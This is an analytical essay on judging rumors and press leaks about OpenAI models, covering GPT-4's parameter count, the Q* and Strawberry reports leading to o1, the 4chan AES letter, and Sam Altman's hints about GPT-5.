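This is about 60,000 times the compute estimated for GPT-4. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, according to *OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* (Knight, 2023). If cost rises in proportion to compute, the version trained on little text would have cost about $900 million, and the one with Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters about $6 trillion. The second would also have needed more than a thousand times as much text as Chinchilla.

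The claim had looked less strange in 2021, when most laboratories relied on a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They had concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to add parameters. According to Romero's April 2022 article, Google, Microsoft and others followed this advice and typically kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute if the amount of text stays fixed, but a hundred times under Chinchilla's ratio, because the text must also grow tenfold.

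Recent growth in model size also seemed to support Feldman's number in 2021. Cerebras noted in its press release that the largest models had grown a thousandfold in three years, to 1 trillion parameters. At that rate, tenfold a year, the largest model would have reached 100 trillion in August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out.

But the line combined sparse and dense models. Those above a trillion parameters were sparse designs, such as mixtures of experts, which need less computation than dense models of the same size. The largest dense models had about half a trillion parameters in April 2022. OpenAI's earlier models also suggested a number below 100 trillion. GPT-3 was about 100 times the size of GPT-2, and another hundredfold increase would have given GPT-4 17.5 trillion parameters.

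The compute check can't rule out a mixture of experts with 100 trillion parameters in total if the model used only a small fraction of them for each token. If GPT-4 had this design and used 1% of its parameters per token, training it on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than Epoch AI's estimate.

Memory is a better test for that case, and someone replying to Juan_Olano began the calculation. If each parameter is a 32-bit (4-byte) number, 100 trillion of them fill 400 terabytes. Even at 2 bytes each, a single copy of the model would fill about 2,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, as much as leading AI chips had in 2022. GPT-3 would fit on five. OpenAI would have needed many copies to serve ChatGPT's customers. Training takes still more memory, which Cerebras put at about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). By late 2022, a reader who did this arithmetic had good grounds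 to reject the picture without knowing anything about OpenAI's plans.

### How large GPT-4 probably was

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and at the launch it cited competition as one of its reasons for withholding the number. The claim therefore can't be checked against an official figure. It is still reasonable to count the rumor as false, because Altman, the company's chief, twice denied this exact figure and the arithmetic supports his denials. The correct number is much harder to find out.

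Ten days after the launch, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters* attributed the figure to eight anonymous sources. It added that Semafor had correctly reported Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and GPT-4's use in the search engine Bing before either was officially announced. That record makes the report more credible than an anonymous post.

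The phrase "eight sources" may suggest more agreement than there was, because the number could have been known to all eight people or to just one. Semafor's article was a history of Elon Musk, Altman and OpenAI. *GPT 4*, a reference page on LifeArchitect.ai, quotes the article as saying that Semafor "spoke to eight people familiar with the inside story", but there is a gap in the quotation between those words and the sentence about the model's size.

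The reference page lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters, but the footnote cites Semafor's sentence about 1 trillion. The page also gives the model's size as 5.7 times that of GPT-3, which is correct for 1 trillion parameters, while 1.76 trillion would be ten times. Someone apparently updated the main figure without changing the footnote or the ratio, so a reader who trusted the footnote would wrongly think that Semafor had reported 1.76 trillion.

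Later in 2023, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a more detailed leak. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) summarizes the claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, and had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. The numbers are consistent, since 16 times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, but invented numbers could be too. SemiAnalysis had already taken a position on the subject before the launch, when its *The AI Brick Wall* argued that dense models were approaching a practical limit and that GPT-4 would get past it.

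A mixture of experts would explain why Altman's 2021 description seems so far off. If GPT-4 used two of the 16 experts for each token, as is common in such designs, its active size would be about 222 billion parameters, not much more than GPT-3's 175 billion. That size also fits estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The LifeArchitect.ai page estimates that OpenAI used 16 trillion training tokens, and 6 × 222 billion × 16 trillion comes to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because outside estimates of GPT-4's compute and training text may be based on the same leaks.

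In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that listed a model called "GPT-MoE 1.8T" (MoE means mixture of experts). Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and former OpenAI intern, then wrote on X about training "GPT-4-1.8T" on the company's new chips. Nvidia could well have known the real number because it sold chips to OpenAI. But the 1.8 trillion figure had been public for months, and an engineer could have taken it from the press as a realistic example for the slide. Windows Report also considered whether the slide referred to a later model.

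In 2024, Cerebras introduced a system for models of up to 24 trillion parameters, which it promoted as ten times the size of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder. That implies GPT-4 had about 2.4 trillion parameters at most, roughly a fortieth of Feldman's figure. This suggests that Cerebras no longer stood by its chief executive's 2021 claim, but it adds little to the case for 1.8 trillion because the company probably relied on public estimates too.

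| Source | Size | Could it be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March 2023 | 1 trillion | Yes, it came before the other reports and cited people with inside knowledge |
| SemiAnalysis, 2023 | 1.8 trillion, mixture of experts | Probably, since it gave a different number and much more detail |
| Nvidia, March 2024 | 1.8 trillion, mixture of experts | Unclear, since Nvidia had access but the number was already public |
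| Cerebras, 2024 | At most about 2.4 trillion | Probably not |

There are therefore about two independent reports, and they differ by almost a factor of two. Semafor's source may have rounded "more than a trillion" down to a trillion, or one of the reports may be wrong. GPT-4 seems likely to have between 1 and 2 trillion parameters in total, which would make the rumor too high by a factor of 50 to 100. Romero's replacement forecast, from April 2022, was probably too low. He expected a dense, text-only model with 175 to 280 billion parameters.

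### A better signal from Microsoft Germany

On 9 March 2023, Microsoft's German subsidiary held an event for business customers. Andreas Braun, its chief technology officer, mentioned almost in passing that GPT-4 would arrive the following week. Hahn (2023) reported the remark in *GPT-4 is coming next week* for the German technology site Heise, which had attended the event. In her translation, Braun also promised "multimodal models", which work with more than text, and said they would offer new possibilities, "for example videos".

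Many readers were skeptical. Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #21*, mentioned doubts about the source's quality. The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment but pointed to a 16 March event where Microsoft's chief executive was due to talk about AI in the workplace. This partly supported the date, though Microsoft could have held the event without a new model.

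OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March, five days after Braun spoke. Even before the launch, his claim about the date deserved more trust than Feldman's claim about the size. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and had to prepare its own products for the model, so one of its technology chiefs was well placed to know the date. Braun also spoke under his own name in front of customers and a reporter, and a mistake would have been obvious within ten days. Feldman was describing a model several years away, and by the time anyone could check his prediction, most people would probably have forgotten who made it.

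Braun was less reliable about what the model could do. "Multimodal" was right, because GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, although most customers could use only text at first. Altman had been less accurate on this point, telling the 2021 meetup that the model would be text-only. He may have been describing the plan at the time; The Decoder suggested that the model he had in mind could have become GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 could neither process nor generate video when it came out, so Braun's claim about video was false if he meant GPT-4, as most listeners would have assumed. He may instead have been describing what Microsoft would offer more generally, since he spoke of "models" in the plural and a colleague at the same event explained how multimodal AI can turn text into images, music and video.

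As with Feldman's remark, retellings of Braun's were less accurate than the original. Digital Trends' *Microsoft will launch ChatGPT 4 with AI videos next week* got the model's name wrong and suggested that users might be able to create videos from text prompts. Braun had not said whether videos would be an input or an output, and The Decoder had warned readers not to assume that GPT-4 could generate them. Windows Central's *GPT-4 will be introduced next week* (2023) made the same suggestion and said that "next week" began on 19 March, but the week after Braun's talk began on Monday 13 March.

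| Version | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | GPT-4 will come out in the week after 9 March | True (14 March) |
| Braun | It will be multimodal | True (it accepted images) |
| Braun | It will offer possibilities such as video | False at launch, on the plain reading |
| Windows Central | It will come out in the week beginning 19 March | False (five days too late) |
| Digital Trends | It may create videos from text prompts | False at launch |

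A reader who relied on Windows Central would have concluded that Braun got the date wrong. Averaging his claims into one accuracy score would also hide that he probably knew the date from Microsoft's own preparations but may have known the features only in outline.

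## Judging press reports of secret research, from Q* to o1

Feldman and Braun made their claims about GPT-4 under their own names, but reports about secret research usually rely on unnamed sources. Readers have to work out from the wording what those sources saw themselves and what they only heard or concluded.

The best-known example is from 22 November 2023, when Reuters and the news site The Information each reported that OpenAI had made a secret breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). On 17 November, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman with a short public statement that left most people guessing about the reason. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. The Q* story spread quickly, partly because it seemed to explain the dismissal.

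### What the sources could have seen

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) contains four claims that need to be judged separately: that OpenAI had a project called Q*, that its model could solve grade-school mathematics, that staff researchers had warned the board in a letter, and that the letter had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

There is good evidence that the project existed. After Reuters contacted OpenAI, Mira Murati, a senior executive, sent staff a message. One person told Reuters that the message acknowledged both Q* and a letter to the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Both accounts could be true of the same message, since an employee who read a line such as "the press will report on a project called Q*" might well take it as an admission.

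The Information also reported details that Reuters lacked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, The Information named Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the researchers behind Q*, building on work by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A demonstration had supposedly been circulating inside the company for weeks.

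A week later, The Verge asked Altman about the reports, and he replied, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation in _OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q* project_, because he could simply have denied an invented story. That seems right about the project's existence, but Altman didn't say which parts of the reports were accurate, so his answer isn't evidence for the letter.

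A single source told Reuters that, given "vast computing resources", the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, which had made researchers very optimistic. An employee can see test results and colleagues' reactions, so the source may have had direct knowledge of both. Reuters also reported that some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. This is a forecast, and an insider can accurately report that colleagues believe it even if it later turns out to be wrong.

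Reuters could not verify the model's abilities, and solving grade-school math problems sounds too modest a result for so much excitement. OpenAI had published a set of 8,500 such problems in 2021 and had moved on to harder ones by May 2023, as Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ pointed out. Perhaps the researchers cared more about how the model reached its answers than about the score, but the press reports didn't describe the method.

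Two people told Reuters about the letter but didn't specify the safety concerns in it, and Reuters didn't say whether either had read it. Reuters couldn't get a copy, and the staff who supposedly wrote it didn't respond to requests for comment. According to International Business Times' _OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*_, a source then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

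One version of Reuters' report says researchers "wrote" a letter to the board, while another, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), says they "sent" it. If they wrote a letter that never reached the board, Reuters' two sources and The Verge's one could all have been telling the truth. Reuters' extra source doesn't settle the question, because outsiders don't know what access any of the sources had, and nobody has published the letter.

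The claim about its role in the dismissal is the weakest of the four. Reuters' two sources called the letter and Q* key developments before the dismissal, but they also described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. The story's web address leaves out the other grievances and includes the words "precipitated by letter to board". Only the directors who voted could say with authority why they did, and Reuters didn't attribute the claim to any of them.

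Better evidence came later, when the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI said that the decision to fire Altman arose from a loss of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary is not a neutral source, because OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published nothing else from it. But testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 fits the same explanation. Sutskever, who was on the board in 2023, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to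 another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The letter theory is even less plausible if The Information was right that Q* grew out of Sutskever's own work, because he would have known about it without the letter.

Some claims changed between versions of the story. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote that the letter had told directors about the mathematics result, whereas Reuters had reported the result separately, from a single source. He also described the letter as "sent by the board". International Business Times wrote that, according to Reuters, Murati had told staff the letter led to Altman's dismissal. Reuters appears to have first published that claim, which would explain the word "precipitated" in the article's web address. Reuters' reworded text says only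 that her message acknowledged Q* and a letter, but readers of the first version would have thought a named executive had confirmed the most dramatic part of the story.

### Guessing the method from its name

Outsiders had few details, so they tried to infer the method from the name. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert began with what he called a "tin hat theory" that Q* combined Q-learning with A* search. Many others had the same idea.

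Q-learning is a way of learning by trial and error. For each situation s and possible action a, a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it takes that action and then continues as well as possible. After each action, it moves the estimate closer to

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the best next action. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The move that reaches the exit is then worth 1, the best move before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Once the program has learned these values, it can leave the maze by always choosing the move with the highest value. DeepMind used a version of this method in 2013 to play Atari games. Textbooks write Q* for the perfect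 version of these estimates, and the name may have meant only that.

A* is a method from 1968 for finding the cheapest route through a network. For each point n that it reaches, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. It always continues from the point with the lowest total. A driver's route with 30 kilometers behind it and about 50 to go (80 in all) therefore comes before one with 10 behind it and about 90 to go (100). The two methods combine naturally, because a program can use Q-learning to learn the estimate h(n). Researchers had already tried this on puzzles such as Rubik's Cube.

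To use this in a language model, OpenAI would have needed something to search through. _The Q* hypothesis_ (Lambert, 2023), published two days after the Reuters report, proposed that the search ran over steps of written reasoning. It combined two ideas published in May 2023. One was Tree of Thoughts, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, in which a language model writes several possible next steps, continues from the promising ones and abandons the rest. The other was process supervision, from OpenAI.

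Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision, the usual alternative, rewards only a correct final answer. If a five-step solution has a mistake in the third step, the model learns from outcome supervision only that the solution failed. With process supervision, it also learns that the first two steps were correct. OpenAI found that a second model trained to check each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one that judged only complete solutions. But labeling the steps was laborious. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had hired people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

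Lambert suggested that OpenAI was now using AI to label the steps, which would explain the "vast computing resources", and then training the model on the scored trees of reasoning. He thought this was a much smaller leap than people believed. Understanding AI guessed more broadly that Q* was an attempt to combine a language model with the kind of search used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and ideally to train the combination with reinforcement learning.

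In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and explained a little of how it worked. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems in a chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.

Three of the researchers said more in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman recalled that OpenAI had built several "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and that a model trained with the new method then beat them all. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back, which he had not expected from a program that only predicts the next token. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to enable such behavior, but it appeared almost by itself when they let the model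 think for longer as a baseline.

Lambert at first assumed that o1 used rewards for each step and some search while answering. By the end of 2024, he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that o1 instead writes one long chain of thought without branching into a tree. He also argued that its training rewards depend mainly on results a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. He still thought OpenAI might have used step rewards to create some early examples. OpenAI has not published the full method, so this account is also a reconstruction.

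On this evidence, the guess that Q* involved process supervision was closer than the guess that it combined Q-learning with A*. Lambert was right that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on written, step-by-step reasoning, but probably wrong about tree search and about rewarding every step. Understanding AI was also right about reinforcement learning, but the AlphaGo-style search it suggested probably wasn't part of the final model.

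The Information originally reported that Sutskever had started a project in 2021 called GPT-Zero, in which a language model would get more time and computing power to produce an answer. This was the closest description of o1 because it contained the model's central idea, but most of the speculation was about the letter Q and the asterisk.

A guess could have been right about Q* and wrong about o1, because the 2023 project may have worked differently from the model OpenAI released ten months later. Lightman's mention of "bespoke systems" shows that the company tried several approaches.

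### A document about broken encryption

About eight and a half hours after The Information's article, someone posted what looked like part of an internal letter on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to the letter, OpenAI's system had found a way to break AES-192, a version of the encryption standard that protects much of the world's private data. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* also mentions a claim that the system had suggested changes to its own design.

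The best way to judge such a document is by where it came from and who has handled it since. Nobody knows who wrote this one, who was meant to receive it or how it left the company, and it can't be traced back further than the anonymous post. The Reuters report at least came from journalists who knew who their sources were and said what they had failed to verify.

Anyone with a search engine could have found the obscure details in the letter that believers cited as evidence of inside access. The letter mentioned TUNDRA, a US National Security Agency project, and a statistical technique called Tau. Der Spiegel had published an NSA document about both in 2014, which describes TUNDRA as the work of students in an NSA program. The name Q* had also been public since the previous afternoon.

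The argument that nobody could have written such a convincing fake in eight hours is weak. The text is short, and thousands of people with some technical knowledge were following the story that evening. If several of them wrote fakes, the most convincing one would have spread furthest. The lack of obvious mistakes is also weak evidence that the text was real, because few readers knew enough about both AI and cryptography to spot them.

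Some attempts to debunk the letter were also poor. Breaking AES-192 would not prove P = NP, as one popular argument claimed. P = NP means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, while AES-192 has a key of fixed length. The letter's claim was not mathematically impossible, but it was doubtful because there was no evidence for it.

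Altman said "unfortunate leak" when The Verge asked him about reports of a Q* breakthrough, so he probably meant the news stories. Turing Church later linked the phrase to the wrong leak by quoting it just after introducing the 4chan letter, though it added that it wasn't clear which leak he meant.

A break of a cipher is unusually easy to demonstrate, because an outsider can encrypt a message with a secret key and ask the claimant to read it. The 4chan letter gave readers nothing to check, though it claimed far more than Anthropic did in July 2026, when the company announced that its AI had found new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic published two papers describing the attacks in full and consulted academics about whether the findings were valid. In June, it had told the designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, about the attack on their system. The other attack was on AES, but only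 on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) describes further cryptographic weaknesses. The two companies found them in tests of other, unreleased models, and these findings do not support the letter.

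### Strawberry

In July 2024 Reuters published a better-supported story, *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*. It relied on a person familiar with the project and on an internal OpenAI document that Reuters reporters had seen in May. Reuters also reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*.

A document avoids the risk that a source misremembers a conversation, but Reuters couldn't determine the exact date of this one or how close Strawberry was to release. The document described what OpenAI hoped Strawberry would do but not how it worked, and the source called the plan a work in progress. It was good evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but much weaker evidence of what the models could already do.

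OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead and browse the web on their own to do what it called "deep research", with help from a "CUA", or computer-using agent. It was training and testing them on a "deep-research" dataset, and it also planned to test them on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

Reuters had only its human sources for the method. One said that Strawberry involved a special kind of post-training, the tuning done after pre-training. One compared it to Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Stanford researchers developed in 2022. In STaR, a model produces its own training data by writing out its reasoning for many problems whose answers are known. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, train the model on them and repeat the process with the improved model.

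There was separate evidence about Q*'s abilities. Earlier that year, two sources had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*, in which it answered difficult science and mathematics questions that publicly available models couldn't. They saw the results first-hand, but OpenAI had presumably chosen the questions. Four others had heard the company say in private pitches that it was close to releasing models with much better reasoning. Their accounts are evidence of what OpenAI was telling its partners, but the company had an obvious interest in making its pitches sound exciting.

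Altman had been more cautious in public. In an interview with Lex Fridman that spring, he declined to discuss Q* and said of better reasoning, "We haven't cracked the code yet", according to Futurism's _Star F*ckers_.

Many people also wrongly assumed that the new codename came from a popular joke at the time about chatbots failing to count the letter r in "strawberry". Brown later said it was a complete coincidence. When the team saw the counting question online, they worried that someone inside had leaked the name. As far as Lightman knew, someone had been eating strawberries when the project needed a name.

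### What OpenAI released

OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September 2024, two months after the Strawberry story. Metz (2024) confirmed in Bloomberg that "Strawberry" was the company's internal name for the model.

OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on two sets of math problems. The AIME is a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, and MATH is a collection of competition problems. The table also includes the full o1, which OpenAI released in December, after some users had briefly gained access to it by accident.

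| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one attempt per problem | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

The improvement was very large, but OpenAI presented it in the most flattering way. Its post opens with the claim that o1 ranks among the top 500 students in the US on the AIME. This rests on a score of 93%, which the unreleased full model reached when a separate scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. The model that customers could use that day got 45% with one attempt. (OpenAI also gives GPT-4o's average as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table, without explaining the difference.)

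OpenAI's other main finding was that o1 did better the longer it thought. Its accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the computing power it used while answering. The charts have a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computing power. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the chart of answering time by collecting many answers, sorting them by length and comparing their accuracy. The chart therefore doesn't show that OpenAI could already directly control how long the model thought.

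The gains were also uneven. Human reviewers didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. ARC Prize found only modest scores on ARC-AGI, its test of abstract visual puzzles, and asked why they were so much lower than the mathematics results.

o1-preview lacked the autonomous research ability that Reuters had described in July as a plan of uncertain timing. According to Metz, it couldn't even browse the web or accept uploaded files. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, and in February it released a web research tool called deep research. The names "Computer-Using Agent" and "deep research" both match the 2024 document, and an outsider was unlikely to have guessed them.

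| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, November 2023 | OpenAI had a project called Q* | True |
| Reuters, November 2023 | Its model could solve grade-school mathematics problems | Probably true, but OpenAI never confirmed it |
| Reuters, November 2023 | Researchers warned the board in a letter | Cannot be settled |
| Reuters, November 2023 | The letter and Q* were key developments before Altman's dismissal | Probably false as an explanation of the dismissal |
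| 4chan, November 2023 | OpenAI's system had broken AES-192 | No credible evidence, so best treated as false |
| Reuters, July 2024 | Strawberry was formerly Q* | Probably true |
| Reuters, July 2024 | Strawberry would greatly improve reasoning | True, especially in mathematics |
| Reuters, July 2024 | It used a special kind of post-training | True |
| Reuters, July 2024 | It resembled STaR | Probably true in outline |
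| Reuters, July 2024 | OpenAI planned models that would research the web on their own | True of the plan, but not of o1-preview |

The verdict on post-training is based on OpenAI's own description of its reinforcement learning. *o1 a technical primer* reached the same conclusion from the company's statements, and attributed the innovation mainly to the training process and data rather than the model's architecture. The comparison with STaR is harder to confirm. In both cases a model learns from its own successful attempts, but there are many ways to do this with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't said which it used.

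### Could a careful reader have seen reasoning models coming?

Many of the ideas behind o1 were public by the end of 2023. In 2021 OpenAI showed that using more computing power per question could improve answers. A model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model chose the best, which worked about as well as a single model 30 times larger. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that language models give better answers when prompted to reason step by step.

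OpenAI's hiring was another clue. Noam Brown had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, and when he joined in 2023 he announced that he would try to make their methods general. He wrote that answers might become 1,000 times slower and more expensive, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Brown's former employer, Meta, thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Brown to work on it.

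A reader could have predicted from this that OpenAI would build models that think longer, and that they would improve most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI came close to this prediction in its article on Q*. It doubted that Q* was the crucial breakthrough to AGI, but thought it might be an important step toward general reasoning. It also identified the main obstacle, which was checking solutions automatically so that training wouldn't depend on people labeling every step.

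The timing and size of the improvement were much harder to predict. Understanding AI suspected that a truly general reasoning system would need a more fundamental architectural change, but o1 made substantial progress without one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said there was no evidence that anything under development at OpenAI was on a path to AGI, and thought it unlikely that the company had ideas nobody else was pursuing. He may have been right about the ideas, but OpenAI was the first to turn them into a product with results like these.

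Suppose a reader in December 2023 had written, "By the end of 2024, OpenAI will release a model that spends much longer on hard questions and at least doubles its predecessor's score on a competition mathematics exam." With the clues then available, a probability of around 40% would have been reasonable. The claim came true, so that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.36, while someone who dismissed the story as hype and said 5% would have received a worse 0.90.

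Much more confidence would have been hard to justify, because the researchers themselves didn't have it. Brown said OpenAI believed that something in this direction had to work, but that the path was never clear and much of the research failed. Lightman was less convinced than Brown until he saw the model correct itself. Akkaya had been at the company for five and a half years and had first expected robotics to lead to AGI. She said the new approach was not obvious to her "for the longest time".

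## Reading company leaders' hints, with GPT-5 as the test

A chief executive who talks about an unreleased model has often seen its test results, so he knows far more about it than a chip supplier or an anonymous account. But he also benefits when people get excited about it. In 2024 and 2025, Sam Altman made a series of public remarks about GPT-5 and AGI, most of them vague and a few specific. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It beat the company's earlier models on most tests, but many users disliked it, and some observers took the disappointment as a sign that AI progress was coming to an end.

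### How much a chief executive's praise is worth

Praise from chief executives is weak evidence that a model is a major advance, because they would probably praise an ordinary model too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the next model a 30% chance of being a major advance, and that executives praise 95% of major advances and 85% of modest ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1, so the praise raises the reader's estimate to only 32%.

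Suppose that executives ask the public to expect less before 10% of major advances and 30% of modest ones. Such a request has a likelihood ratio of one third, so it lowers the estimated chance of a major advance from 30% to about 13%. An executive knows the same things whether he raises expectations or lowers them, but he tells the reader much more when he speaks against his own interest.

Altman had a lot to gain from attention, because his plans were very expensive. About a week after the GPT-5 launch, he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. That may well have been true, but the reporters couldn't check it, and it helped justify building more data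 centers.

Company leaders can also benefit from asking people to expect less, because a model is received better when it exceeds expectations. Before GPT-4 came out, Altman predicted that people would be disappointed.

What the speaker could have known at the time also matters. An executive with a finished model can describe what he has seen, but when the model is more than a year away, he is forecasting, and his access to the company's research helps much less.

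### What Altman said

In the March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman where he declined to discuss Q*, Altman said he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He was forecasting, since the launch was almost a year and a half away.

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Then, on 20 January, he denied that OpenAI had built AGI and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". The two statements are compatible, since a company can know how to build something without having built it. But his request gave little guidance on what to expect from GPT-5, because he was responding to rumors about AGI and didn't say what the "100x" measured.

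His most useful hint came in mid-February. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, he offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap and outlined the improvements he expected in GPT-5, which would combine OpenAI's ordinary chatbot models and its reasoning models in a single system. In April he announced a further delay and released two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the meantime.

On the eve of the launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. He made no claim with it, so no result could prove him wrong. Fans could take the picture as a boast about the model's power or as a joke.

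He made his best-known comparison during the launch. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) quotes him likening GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". The remark came too late to explain people's hopes in the preceding months, but it gave reviewers a standard to apply.

| Date | Statement | Could outsiders test it? | Result |
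|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3 | Only with an agreed measure | Depends on the measure |
| January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Not until someone builds it | Cannot be settled |
| January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | No, because of "may" | Cannot be settled |
| 20 January 2025 | OpenAI will not deploy AGI next month | Yes | True |
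| 20 January 2025 | Fans should cut their expectations "100x" | No | Cannot be settled |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 will come first, then GPT-5 as a single system | Yes | True |
| 6 August 2025 | Picture of the Death Star | No | No claim to settle |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert in anything | Partly | False as worded |

The two claims that came true described what OpenAI would or wouldn't release. Altman controlled those decisions, and a wrong claim would have been obvious within months.

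### What OpenAI released

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model answered the hard ones. A program called a router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the question, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". At the launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that GPT-5 "aims to think just the perfect amount" (AIwire, 2025).

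OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported high scores, with 94.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. GPT-5 also scored 88% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing. OpenAI ran the models at a high reasoning setting, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

The SWE-bench score also leaves out 23 of the 500 problems, because OpenAI couldn't run them reliably on its own systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, it would have scored about 71%, and its slight reported lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%, would have become a deficit.

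GPT-5 did worse on abstract visual puzzles. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that it scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16% for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the two were almost level, at 65.7% and 66.7%. But GPT-5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests. A reader would have been right to expect the best model on average, but not the best at everything.

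GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 at its release. Altman's hints had been about intelligence, but customers who paid by the token might have cared more that input cost one twenty-fourth as much.

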